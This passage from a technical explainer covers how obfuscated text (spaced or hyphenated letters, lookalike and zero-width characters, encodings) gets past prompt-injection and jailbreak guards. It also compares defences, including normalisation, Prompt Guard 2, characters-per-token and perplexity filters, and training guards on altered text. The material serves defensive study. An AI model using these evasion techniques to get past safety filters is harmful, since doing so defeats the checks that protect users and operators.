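Case folding causes worse problems in some languages other than English. Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, each with its own capital. The standard conversion turns the dotless capital into the dotted small letter, so "ILIK SU" (lukewarm water) in a recipe becomes "ilik su" (bone marrow water). German "Maße" (measurements) becomes "masse", the same as "Masse" (mass). In program code, case folding would merge `Ham` and `ham`, which can be two different variables.

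### Spaces and separators

Whitespace collapse reduces any run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to one space. It lets a filter find the phrase "pineapple juice" when the two words stand on different lines. It doesn't repair "h a m", which has only single spaces. Python uses indentation to show which commands belong together, so collapsing whitespace can destroy a program:

```
if hot:
    stir()
serve()
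```

Suppose a Python program has `stir()` indented under `if hot:` and `serve()` on the next line without indentation. It serves the dish whether or not it is hot. Collapsing the line breaks and indentation into single spaces gives `if hot: stir() serve()`, which no longer runs, and a reader can't tell from that line alone whether to serve a cold dish.

Removing all separators repairs "h a m" and "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" but loses more information. "Pineapple is now here" and "Pineapple is nowhere" have opposite meanings, but both become "pineappleisnowhere" without spaces, so no program can tell from the cleaned string which one was written.

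The word "nowhere" has six gaps between its letters. Each gap can hold a space or nothing, which gives 2⁶ = 64 spellings, and removing the spaces turns them all into the same string. Most of the 64 are nonsense, but at least "nowhere", "now here" and "no where" could appear in a real message. Merging different spacings also causes false matches, such as "ham" in "wash a mug".

A more careful program joins only runs of single letters, so it turns "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" into "pineapple" and leaves "now here" alone. But it misses "pine-apple", since neither half is a single letter. It also turns the subtraction "a-b-c" into "abc", which in algebra means *a* times *b* times *c*.

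### One string in two orders

The same operations can give different results in a different order. Suppose the recipe service joins single letters separated by exactly one space and also collapses runs of spaces. A customer spells out two words with one space between letters and two between words:

| Order | Start | After first step | After second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, then collapse | h·a·m··p·i·e | ham··pie | ham·pie |
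| Collapse, then join | h·a·m··p·i·e | h·a·m·p·i·e | hampie |

A filter that looks for "ham" as a whole word flags the first result but misses the second, because collapsing the double space first removed the only sign of where one word ended.

The order of case folding and lookalike mapping also matters for the Russian word "НАМ". Mapping lookalikes to Latin letters before case folding turns it into "ham". Case folding first gives "нам", and a table of close lookalikes then changes only the middle letter.

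### Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta's first Prompt Guard, as described earlier, missed almost every malicious prompt with spaced-out letters. The model card for its successor, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, lists a "modified tokenizer" meant to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens, but doesn't explain how Meta modified it. The new tokeniser might delete spaces, join single letters or do something else.

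DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* documents a wrapper for running Prompt Guard and lists a preprocessing function that removes "spaces that break apart larger tokens". The wrapper also returns a score for embedded instructions. Version 2 has no separate label for these, so DragonHPC probably wrote the wrapper for the first version. Nothing shows that Meta's new tokeniser works the same way as the preprocessing function.

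One method that would fit DragonHPC's description deletes every space, cuts the result into tokens, and then restores only the original spaces that fall between tokens. If the vocabulary contains "pineapple" and "salsa", this turns "p i n e a p p l e salsa" into "pineapple salsa". It also keeps "ham pie" as two words, provided the vocabulary has no single token for "hampie". But it still loses some real spaces, such as the one in "now here" if the vocabulary contains "nowhere".

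Meta reports that the first version caught 21.2% of a private set of English jailbreaks and the second caught 97.5%, with the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. Meta credits the improvement to a new training objective, and none of the card's figures isolates the effect of the tokeniser. Meta also warns in the card that people may develop attacks specifically to get past the guard.

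The guard accepts 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. If the operator adds a separate cleaning step, it should come before the splitting, because cleaning can reduce the number of tokens. The invented tokeniser from the first section uses seventeen tokens for "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" and two for "pineapple". Splitting first could also divide the spelled-out word between two segments.

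According to Meta's online documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the guard takes a plain string and returns only a label, "benign" or "malicious". Any change the new tokeniser makes to the spaces therefore affects only the guard. The protected model still gets the customer's original text unless the operator cleans that too.

### Which text the protected model gets

Let *x* be the customer's message and *c*(*x*) the cleaned version. The filter checks *c*(*x*), and the operator has to decide whether to pass *x* or *c*(*x*) to the protected model.

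If the model gets *c*(*x*), it answers the same text that the filter checked, but any damage from cleaning ends up in the answer. If a customer asks the recipe service to double 1½ cups of flour, the model would see 11⁄2 and might well say 11 cups instead of 3.

If the model gets *x*, cleaning can damage only the filter's copy, but the filter and the model then work from different texts. Suppose the program removes every space and the filter looks for "ham" as a whole word. The program turns "slice the ham thinly" into "slicethehamthinly", where "ham" is no longer a separate word. The filter misses the word and passes the sentence, which the model reads in its original form.

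*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested cleaning text before a language model reads it, in systems that search web pages and add passages from them to the model's input. The benchmark has 6,200 pages and hides instructions in five ways, with 1,330 pages using zero-width characters. Guo and Wei applied NFKC and removed control characters before indexing the pages. On the zero-width pages, this reduced the share of queries for which the model followed a hidden instruction from 23.2% to 7.8%. On pages that hid instructions in invisible sections of their code, the share fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%, because cleaning characters leaves those sections in place. Cleaning added 5 milliseconds to a median delay of 1,005 milliseconds.

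The cleaning was less reliable inside program code. Of the failures that remained after Guo and Wei's defences, 31% involved zero-width or lookalike characters in code. They note that normalisation can miss these characters when code formatting preserves them. Operators have good reason not to clean code blocks, since doing so can break a program, but any altered words in those blocks then reach the model as written.

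The filter also has to run after any cleaning that affects the model's copy. If it checks "h-a-m" first and a later step removes the hyphens, the model receives "ham", which no filter has checked. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) states the general rule that a system should treat decoded or transformed text as untrusted until it has classified that text again. Schwarz presents this as a design principle and has not tested it as a defence.

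One reasonable compromise is to apply mild operations, such as NFC, to both the model's copy of the text and the filter's, and to use skeletons and separator removal only on the filter's copy. The model then gets fractions, emoji and program code as the customer typed them. The filter also needs the original text, because it can misclassify the text it has changed.

### Comparing the two versions

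The simplest way to use both versions is to check each one and block the message if either check flags it. The rule engine in CASCADE, the defence described earlier, does this with its four views of each input. In the ham example, the check on the original would catch "slice the ham thinly", and the check on the cleaned copy could catch words disguised in the original. But if each check wrongly blocks 0.1% of messages, the pair wrongly blocks between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how often they wrongly block the same messages.

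A filter could also measure how much the cleaning changed. Removing the separators from "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" deletes 8 of 17 characters, or 47%, while "stir-fried rice" loses 2 of 15, or 13%. But an ordinary Persian message may contain many zero-width non-joiners, so a limit that suits English could flag correctly spelled Persian messages.

Comparing a classifier's scores before and after cleaning may give a clearer signal. The toy classifier in the section on token scores gave the hyphenated "pineapple" a probability of 0.25 and the plain word 0.88. The 0.63 gap suggests that the separators were hiding something relevant. Cleaning might also remove the hyphen from a recipe for stir-fried rice, but the recipe's score should hardly change.

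Two studies offer evidence on whether this would work, though neither tested it. Mady and colleagues found that cleaning two English test sets without altered characters left their detector's overall performance the same to four decimal places, so large gaps between raw and cleaned scores should be rare in ordinary English. Khan and P tried six other warning signs, including the model's confidence and whether its answer changed when they reversed the order of the options. They set the limits to give 5% false alarms on familiar kinds of text, but four of the signs had false alarm rates between 8% and 18% on a new set of labels and on other languages. An operator who compares raw and cleaned scores should expect to adjust the limit for each language.

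### Giving both models the same tokens

An operator can also reduce the mismatch by building the filter from the same family of language models as the protected model, so that both use the same tokeniser. This avoids the mismatches in token numbers and training labels described in the first section, but the operator may have to train a new filter whenever the protected model's tokeniser changes.

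If customers can send token numbers directly, the service can convert the numbers to text and tokenise it again. With the invented tokeniser, all twenty token sequences for "pineapple" then become the canonical one, 35 and 32. This removes every difference caused only by unusual cuts, without changing the text.

Giving the guard and the language model the same tokeniser doesn't help with "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e", because both then get the same seventeen tokens and the guard still has to put the word together. Switching tokenisers may not help either. Mady and colleagues compared detectors built on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and all three tokenisers broke words with lookalike letters into smaller pieces. They therefore attribute the weakness to this way of splitting text, not to any one model.

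### Cleaning the training data

Cleaning text may help a classifier in use, but in October 2026 Mady and colleagues reported that cleaning their detector's training data made it worse. They trained the detector on about 1.5 million texts, half by people and half by language models, and varied whether they cleaned the training texts and the test texts. They also trained every version with and without a set of hand-made measures of style, which made eight combinations. They tested these on the hidden part of the RAID benchmark, which has 672,000 texts whose correct labels they never saw.

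The table shows the four versions without the style measures. Each figure is the share of AI-written texts the detector caught with the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of human texts:

| Training texts | Test texts | All AI-written texts | Unaltered ones only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Original | 79.48% | 95.28% | 15.80 |
| Original | Original | 93.78% | 97.17% | 3.39 |
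| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% | 95.44% | 0.92 |
| Original | Cleaned | 96.57% | 96.98% | 0.41 |

Cleaning the test texts improved results by 15.04 points after training on cleaned texts and by 2.79 after training on originals. Cleaning the training texts worsened results by 14.30 points when the test texts were original and by 2.05 when they were cleaned. The versions with the style measures showed the same pattern.

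Cleaning hurt the training because RAID contains altered copies of the same texts. Cleaning makes copies with lookalike letters, zero-width spaces or extra whitespace identical to the originals, and the researchers then discard the duplicates. This reduced a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The detector therefore trained on fewer texts, none of which had these three alterations. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so some of the damage may come from having less RAID data.

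Nearly all the benefit of cleaning the test texts came from two of RAID's twelve categories, lookalike letters and zero-width spaces. After training on original texts, the detector caught 85.78% of texts with lookalike letters and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces. Cleaning raised both to 96.98%, the same as its score on unaltered texts, because the program had restored the original texts. The paper's summary gives a larger increase, from 11.05% and 1.12%, but those starting figures are for the detector trained on cleaned texts, so the comparison combines both changes.

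Each version was trained only once. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times with different random starting points, the results spanned 10.68 points on the same measure. The differences of 14 and 15 points are larger than that, but those of 2 and 3 could be due to chance. The task also differs from blocking words, because a detector of AI-written text looks for patterns of style across a whole passage, while the recipe service has to recover one word.

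### Alterations the designers hadn't seen

A cleaning program usually works well against the changes its designers anticipated. Khan and P, two researchers at Intel, tested how much this anticipation matters. They used 566 short synthetic items and Laya, an open model that assigns a text to one of several named options. Their main fine-tuned version chose the right option for 87.1% of the items before any changes.

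They divided their alterations into groups that the designer of a defence could study and groups held back for the test. They based the first sanitiser only on the groups open to study, and recorded a fingerprint of its code before any results on the held-back groups existed. It deletes zero-width spaces and replaces Cyrillic lookalikes inside Latin words. They wrote the second, "informed" sanitiser with the full list of groups in mind, but also before seeing any results. It applies NFKC normalisation, deletes all format and control characters, removes combining accents after Latin letters, and replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes. Both sanitisers also delete sentences that look like attempts to steer the answer.

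One held-back group consisted of twelve Unicode changes. The figures show how many of the right answers each version of Laya lost because of them:

| Model | No cleaning | First sanitiser | Informed sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fine-tuned version | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Original public version | 36.2% | 25.2% | 2.3% |

For the fine-tuned version, the first sanitiser prevented about a third of the losses and the informed one about 96%. Khan and P treat the second figure as an upper limit on what rules of this kind can achieve, not as a test on unseen changes, because they knew which changes to expect. The difference still suggests that it helps to write rules for whole categories of characters. A program that deletes Unicode's entire "format" category also removes invisible characters its designer never thought of, while one that deletes only the zero-width space leaves them in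 place.

Neither sanitiser measurably changed the fine-tuned version's accuracy on unaltered items. However, choosing between a few options rarely depends on a fraction or an emoji, so the test would have missed most of the damage described above. The informed sanitiser also did worse than no cleaning when Khan and P padded the items with large amounts of extra text. The average rate of successful attacks was 21.6% without cleaning and 26.6% with it.

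Khan and P also trained Laya on altered texts instead of cleaning its input. This reduced the losses from the held-back Unicode changes by only 3.0 points, from 34.7%. Altered training texts had helped Mady and colleagues' detector far more, probably because their training data contained the same kinds of alterations as the test.

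## Filters designed to handle altered text

A cleaning program helps only if it undoes the alteration. Developers have also built filters that work on altered text without cleaning it first. Some flag any text that tokenises oddly, whatever its subject, and others are trained on altered examples. A filter can also take the same tokens, bytes or internal vectors as input that the protected model uses, which should help it recognise the words the model recognises.

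### Counting characters per token

A byte-pair tokeniser has long tokens only for strings that were common in its training sample. Disguised text contains few of those, so it comes out as many short tokens. A simple ratio measures this:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

Suppose a tokeniser attaches each space to the character after it and has one token for every common word. It splits "pineapple" into "pine" and "apple" and gives every remaining character a token of its own:

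| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| pineapple | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| p i n e a p p l e | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| pine-apple | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Core the p i n e a p p l e and cut it into rings | 48 | 16 | 3.0 |
| x = a[i] + b[j] | 15 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 菠萝 (Chinese for "pineapple") | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

In *Broken-Token* (October 2025), Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog proposed blocking text whose ratio of characters to tokens falls below a threshold. They took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and rewrote each one in five ways, using binary code, Base64, leetspeak, reversed text and a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet ("ham" becomes "kdp"). The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o split one 613-character passage into 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in the cipher, so its ratio fell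 from 4.8 to 2.1.

For each of four tokenisers, they looked for the threshold that best separated the ordinary prompts from the rewritten ones:

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

These accuracies slightly overstate the filter's performance, because five sixths of the prompts were disguised. The study also compares the ordinary prompts with one encoding at a time. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. Encodings as different as Base64 and leetspeak are unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so most of the errors were probably the same ordinary prompts, wrongly flagged each time. Ordinary prompts made up half of each comparison, so the false-positive rate would be about 0.8%. The same reasoning gives about 0.4%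 for Llama's tokeniser and 1.2% for Gemma's.

The five encodings did not include letters with separators between them. A message written entirely that way would probably be easy to catch, since a token that holds one letter and one space has a ratio of 2, below all four thresholds. But "pine-apple" would pass. The sentence about coring would also pass, because the ordinary words around the disguised one raise the average to 3.0.

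For mixed text of this kind, Zychlinski and Kainan slide a window along the message, five tokens wide in their example, and check each stretch separately. Five tokens from the middle of "p i n e a p p l e" have a ratio of 2.0, so the window would catch the word. But five short ordinary words can also fall below the threshold. "Is it ok if I" has 13 characters in five tokens, a ratio of 2.6, so the filter could flag a customer's ordinary question about ham that starts that way. The study's accuracy figures are for whole prompts and don't show how often this happens.

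### Program code and other languages

The line of code in the table has a lower ratio than the letter-spaced pineapple because code is full of brackets, operators and one-letter variables, each of which takes a token. None of the seven collections in the *Broken-Token* study consists of program code, so its false-positive rates may not hold for a service whose customers paste in scripts. Web addresses, part numbers and tables of measurements could also trigger false positives.

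In Chinese, the ratio is low because the words are short. "菠萝" has only two characters, so its ratio can't exceed 2.0 even if the tokeniser has a single token for it. Other languages get low ratios because the tokeniser has few long tokens for them. For example, Qwen's tokeniser splits Bengali almost into single characters, so a threshold of 2.69 would block nearly all Bengali text.

Zychlinski and Kainan found that their filter could hardly tell ordinary Chinese and Arabic from disguised English, so they added a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, to separate them. GPT-2's tokeniser has few tokens for other scripts and often cuts a single Chinese character into several pieces. A piece doesn't stand for any text by itself, so decoding it alone gives a placeholder character. The filter decodes every token separately, adds up the lengths of the results and divides by the length of the original text.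 For English, the ratio is exactly 1. The Chinese greeting "你好吗" has three characters and takes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so its ratio is at least 2.

The second tokeniser lets the filter exempt Chinese and Arabic from the threshold, but then disguised Chinese and Arabic also pass. Zychlinski and Kainan left altered text in those scripts out of their study. The second tokeniser doesn't help with code either, because code in Latin letters gives 1, like English.

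### Perplexity filters

An older kind of filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. If the model gives the *i*th of *n* tokens the probability *p*ᵢ, based on the tokens before it, the text's perplexity is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it gives the three tokens of "Cut the ham" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. In "Cut the h a m", the last three tokens might have probabilities of 0.0004, 0.005 and 0.001. The product over all five tokens is 10⁻¹⁰, and the perplexity rises to 100.

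Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters that flag improbable text. The attacks were mostly gibberish strings that an optimisation program had written to make a model ignore its safety training. One filter measured how improbable the whole prompt was, and the other flagged the prompt if any stretch of ten tokens was too improbable. Both caught at least 99% of the attacks on each of the five models. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token filter flagged an average of 8.9%. With one model, the ten-token filter flagged 16%.

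Spelled-out words are harder to detect by perplexity than gibberish, because a good model can soon predict the rest of the word. After "p i n e a p", the next letters are nearly certain. If the first four letters of "pineapple" have a probability of 0.01 each and the other five 0.9 each, the perplexity of the spelled-out word is about 8, lower than that of "Cut the ham". So the better the filter's model predicts spaced letters, the less likely its perplexity is to reveal them. Counting characters per token avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

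In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity with three small models, of 0.27 to 1.7 billion parameters, and found no clear separation between ordinary and disguised prompts. The separation became clear when they also used the number of characters per token. Perplexity alone may have been insufficient because some disguised text is easy to predict. Text in binary code, for example, is hard to read but fairly easy to guess, since there are only two possible digits.

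Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise found that a perplexity filter worked badly on fluent attacks, though it worked very well on strings that people can't read. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can trigger false alarms, and that one threshold may not suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that harmless prompts containing technical documentation, specialist jargon or multilingual text can also have high perplexity.

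### When disguised messages are rare

As with CASCADE's rule engine, most flags would be false alarms in ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 contain disguised words. Its filter catches 99% of the disguised messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 1,000 | 990 |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flags are correct, or 9%. In general, if a share *s* of messages is disguised, the filter catches a share *r* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

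share of flags that are correct = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

Raising *r* from 0.99 to 1 would add ten correct flags. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would remove 8,991 false ones, and about half of the remaining flags would be correct. At the 0.4% rate estimated above for Llama's tokeniser, about one flag in five would be correct, assuming the service's traffic resembles the prompts in the study.

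Blocking every flagged message would therefore mostly punish people who had done nothing unusual. Even a correct flag shows only that the text is disguised. "B u t t e r" has the same ratio of about 1.8 whether or not the recipe service bans the word.

A flag is more useful as a trigger for a second check. Jain and colleagues call it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, but see a use for perplexity filters that pass suspicious prompts on to other defences. In the example, a second check would have to process only 10,980 messages, about 1.1% of the traffic, so it would be practical to clean the text and run a large classifier on it. If this check also caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1%, it would leave about 980 correct flags and 100 false ones. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might well wrongly flag a script full of one-letter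 variables.

### Training on altered text

A classifier can also learn to recognise altered words if its training data includes altered copies of the forbidden examples. If only these examples are altered, the classifier learns to treat odd spelling itself as forbidden.

The toy classifier from the section on token scores shows how quickly this happens. Its bias is fixed at −2 here, every token starts with a weight of 0, and the step size *η* is 0.1. The first training example is "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" with the label 1. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.12, so each token's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.88 for every time the token occurs. The letter "n" occurs once and gains 0.09, while the hyphen occurs eight times and gains 0.70, more than any other token.

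Now a customer types "b-u-t-t-e-r". Its five hyphens add 3.52 to the score and the "e" adds 0.18, for a total of 1.70 and a probability of 0.85. If the operator adds this harmless spelling to the training data with the label 0, the hyphen's weight falls to 0.28, and the letters of "butter" lose weight too:

| Training so far | p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e | b-u-t-t-e-r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 |
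| Hyphenated pineapple, label 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Hyphenated butter added, label 0 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now flags only the pineapple. It still ignores the order of the letters, but a hyphen alone is no longer enough to trigger a flag. A neural classifier can also learn the false rule that a hyphen is enough if the altered training examples all have the same label.

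### A Russian and English guard

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard model for Russian and English, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 464,092 texts. Where they could, they paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. They also applied eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and harmless texts, which produced 38,729 altered examples, about 8% of the training set.

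Their Russian test set uses the same 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests in several forms (a few are missing in some rows):

| Form of the request | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Symbols inserted | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Symbols replaced | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Written in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Typed with the wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |
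| Rewritten informally | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Inserting symbols is the change most like writing "pineapple" with hyphens between its letters, though the guard's training examples had symbols in random places, not in every gap. Inserted symbols raised both error rates, but less than most other changes did. The guard flagged only 1.6% of a larger set of 4,234 unaltered harmless requests, so a comparison with that figure would exaggerate how much the alterations increased the flagging of harmless requests.

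Informal rewriting, which was not part of the training, caused by far the most misses. An experiment on earlier versions also suggests that training a guard on some alterations doesn't prepare it for others. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the keyboard-layout examples from the training data, the guard's miss rate for harmful requests in that form rose from 35.7% to 62.6%.

Altering both harmful and harmless training examples weakens the false rule that odd spelling means a request is harmful, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between catching altered harmful requests and allowing altered harmless ones. Over six rounds of new training data and one change of training objective, the guard repeatedly got better at one only by getting worse at the other. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the limit comes from the data or the size of the model.

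Results for the Qwen Team's guard suggest that size matters. Oblakov and colleagues ran its versions on the same altered requests:

| Guard | Parameters | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 5% | 15% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed far fewer harmful requests than the Qwen guard of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard missed slightly more than HiveTraceGuard-Pro but flagged less than half as many harmless requests. It was slower, taking a median of 152.7 milliseconds per request compared with 14.3 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The comparison somewhat favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the test set and used it while improving their guard.

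### Korean, Polish and 133 languages

KOTOX, a Korean dataset, allows a clearer comparison of classifiers before and after such training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built it from 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral, as described in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. They made three altered versions of each pair, using two to four types of change and applying the same rules to both sentences. The changes include similar-sounding letters, lookalike symbols, swapped syllables, altered spacing and inserted symbols.

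The researchers trained three existing classifiers on the original sentences, on the altered ones or on both. The table gives F1 out of 100:

| Classifier | Training text | Original test text | Altered test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | original | 76.69 | 65.88 |
| HateBERT | altered | 77.19 | 71.65 |
| HateBERT | both | 78.44 | 71.32 |
| RoBERTa | original | 91.86 | 69.98 |
| RoBERTa | altered | 92.02 | 84.97 |
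| RoBERTa | both | 92.68 | 86.94 |
| XLM-R | original | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| XLM-R | altered | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| XLM-R | both | 96.16 | 88.13 |

A good score on ordinary text can mislead an operator about how well a model handles altered text. When trained only on original sentences, XLM-R was the best of the three models on originals and the worst on altered text. That training slightly lowered its score on altered text, which had been 56.80. Training on altered text raised that score by almost 36 points without lowering its score on originals.

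Lee and colleagues used the same rules to make the training and test sentences, so the scores don't show how the classifiers would handle a new kind of alteration. They also don't show how much better the classifiers became at joining split words, because the altered-text scores cover all the changes together.

*Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, scored only 0.41 on a test of hateful messages with spaces inserted into words. Its developers added a cleaning step that repairs spacing, lookalike letters, repeated characters and leetspeak. With cleaning, the share of predictions that changed when text was altered fell from 8.7% to 3.0% across six kinds of alteration. Cleaning removed all of the effect of lookalike letters and most of the effect of inserted spaces, so an operator may do better to combine a trained classifier with cleaning than to rely on either alone.

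*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard that the Chinese company Ant Group developed for AI agents, in four versions with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The developers generated training examples with 74 open models, and the guard covers risks that include requests disguised by encoding or a change of language. All versions reached an F1 of at least 94% on the developers' own test in 133 languages. The largest reached 91.29% on 3,435 examples they adapted from other benchmarks. These scores combine altered and ordinary requests, so a guard could reach them while doing badly on split words.

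### Random tokenisation during training

Developers can also train a model on unusual token sequences without changing the text. The recipe service could show its classifier "pineapple" as "pine, apple" in one round, as "pin, e, apple" in the next, and later as nine single letters, with the same label each time. This helps the classifier learn about the smaller pieces, which it can't do if it always gets the word in its usual tokens.

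StochasTok, an existing method for choosing the splits, picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller tokens and repeats. It can't produce every possible split. For example, if the vocabulary contains "pineapple", "pi", "ne" and "apple", but neither "pine" nor "neapple", the method can't produce "pi, ne, apple", because the first cut would have to create one of the two missing tokens. The splits it can produce also aren't equally likely.

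In April 2026, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, compared this method with two of their own that give every split with a chosen number of cuts an equal chance. One cuts each original token separately. The other, Uniform-K, chooses among the splits of the whole text, so a new token can also cross an old boundary. The researchers trained a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using 10,000 questions with ten random splits each. They then tested it on questions in their usual tokens and in random ones:

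| Splits during training | Extra cuts per original token | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with random tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

With enough cuts, the training removed the whole drop in accuracy and left accuracy on ordinary tokens about the same. The model needs no extra compute to run afterwards. The choice of method mattered more when the researchers searched for the splits most likely to cause a wrong answer. Accuracy then fell to 6.1% with ordinary training and to 69.6% with Uniform-K.

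Changing only the examples in the prompt helped less. Steger and colleagues gave a larger Llama model ten solved questions before each new one. The model answered 70.3% of randomly split questions correctly when the examples used their usual tokens, and about 81% when the examples were randomly split too.

These experiments tested question answering rather than filtering, and none added a separator. Learning to join "p, i, n, e" might help a classifier join the same letters across hyphens, or the classifier might treat the hyphens as word boundaries. A developer could test this by adding both random splits and separators to the training data, then removing each in turn.

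### Working on bytes

A filter that shares the protected model's tokeniser can still miss words whose letters have been separated, as described earlier. A filter that reads bytes avoids token boundaries. The nine bytes of "pineapple" occur in the same order in the hyphenated version, with a hyphen's byte between each adjacent pair.

The table of a byte-level classifier needs only 256 rows, one for each possible byte, so ordinary text trains the row for every common letter. But the row for "p" carries no information about pineapples, so the layers above the table have to learn which combinations of letters matter. From unaltered recipes, they learn combinations of neighbouring letters. In the hyphenated word, each letter is two places from the next, so a byte-level classifier still benefits from altered training examples.

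A filter that reads bytes also needs more computation. At 4.5 characters per token, English text has 4.5 times as many bytes as tokens. The number of position pairs in a standard attention layer grows with the square of the length, so reading bytes produces about 20 times as many pairs. Google's Perspective model, described earlier, reduced the computation by averaging neighbouring positions.

Reading text as bytes doesn't solve the problem of lookalike letters either. The Latin "a" is the single byte 97, while the Cyrillic "а" is the two bytes 208 and 176. A classifier has to learn from examples that people read both as the same letter, and the extra byte shifts every later letter by one place.

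The best evidence that this approach works in practice is that the Perspective model outperforms its rivals on disguised text, but that result doesn't measure the effect of separators apart from other kinds of disguise.

### Using the protected model's vectors

The protected model has to recognise a disguised word to answer a question about it, so its internal vectors should contain evidence of that recognition. A small classifier can read them. If *h*ᵢ is the vector at position *i* in some layer, the simplest version computes a score for every position:

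*z*ᵢ = *b* + *w* · *h*ᵢ

This is the same toy classifier, but its input now includes information the protected model has computed from the context. The detokenisation probe described earlier showed that such a score can indicate whether the model has combined a word's pieces into the whole word. A filter for the recipe service would need different training examples, with plain and altered versions of "pineapple" under one label and plain and altered versions of other foods under the other.

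The choice of layer matters. Llama 2-7B needed more layers to put together words split into six pieces than words split into two, so a classifier that works well for "pine, apple" might read the vectors too early when the word is split into nine letters. How the classifier combines scores from different positions also matters, because the whole word can appear no earlier than its last letter. Suppose that position has a score of 3 and the sixteen before it each have a score of −2. The maximum is 3, but the average is −1.7, which hides the word.

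Taking the maximum brings back false alarms. If each position has a false-positive rate of 0.01% and the errors are independent, a message of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring positions share much of their information, but the threshold still has to be far stricter than for a single score per message.

Guards built this way can be fast. PGuard, mentioned in the first section, uses vectors that the protected model has already computed. *SingGuard-NSFA* applies the same kind of small classifier, which its developers call a head, to the guard's own vectors. They train only the heads. A check takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, and increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds. An operator could add a head for pineapple and another for ham with almost no slowdown.

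The developers also trained heads on the vectors of Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, without changing the guard. With these heads, it outscored all the other outside guards on their three tests. So a model's vectors can contain useful evidence that its normal output doesn't reflect. But if the guard's vectors don't represent "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" as a word, a head trained on them can't detect that word. A head on the protected model's vectors would at least have access to any word that model recognised. A direct comparison would give both heads the same words with their letters separated and count the words that only one head catches.

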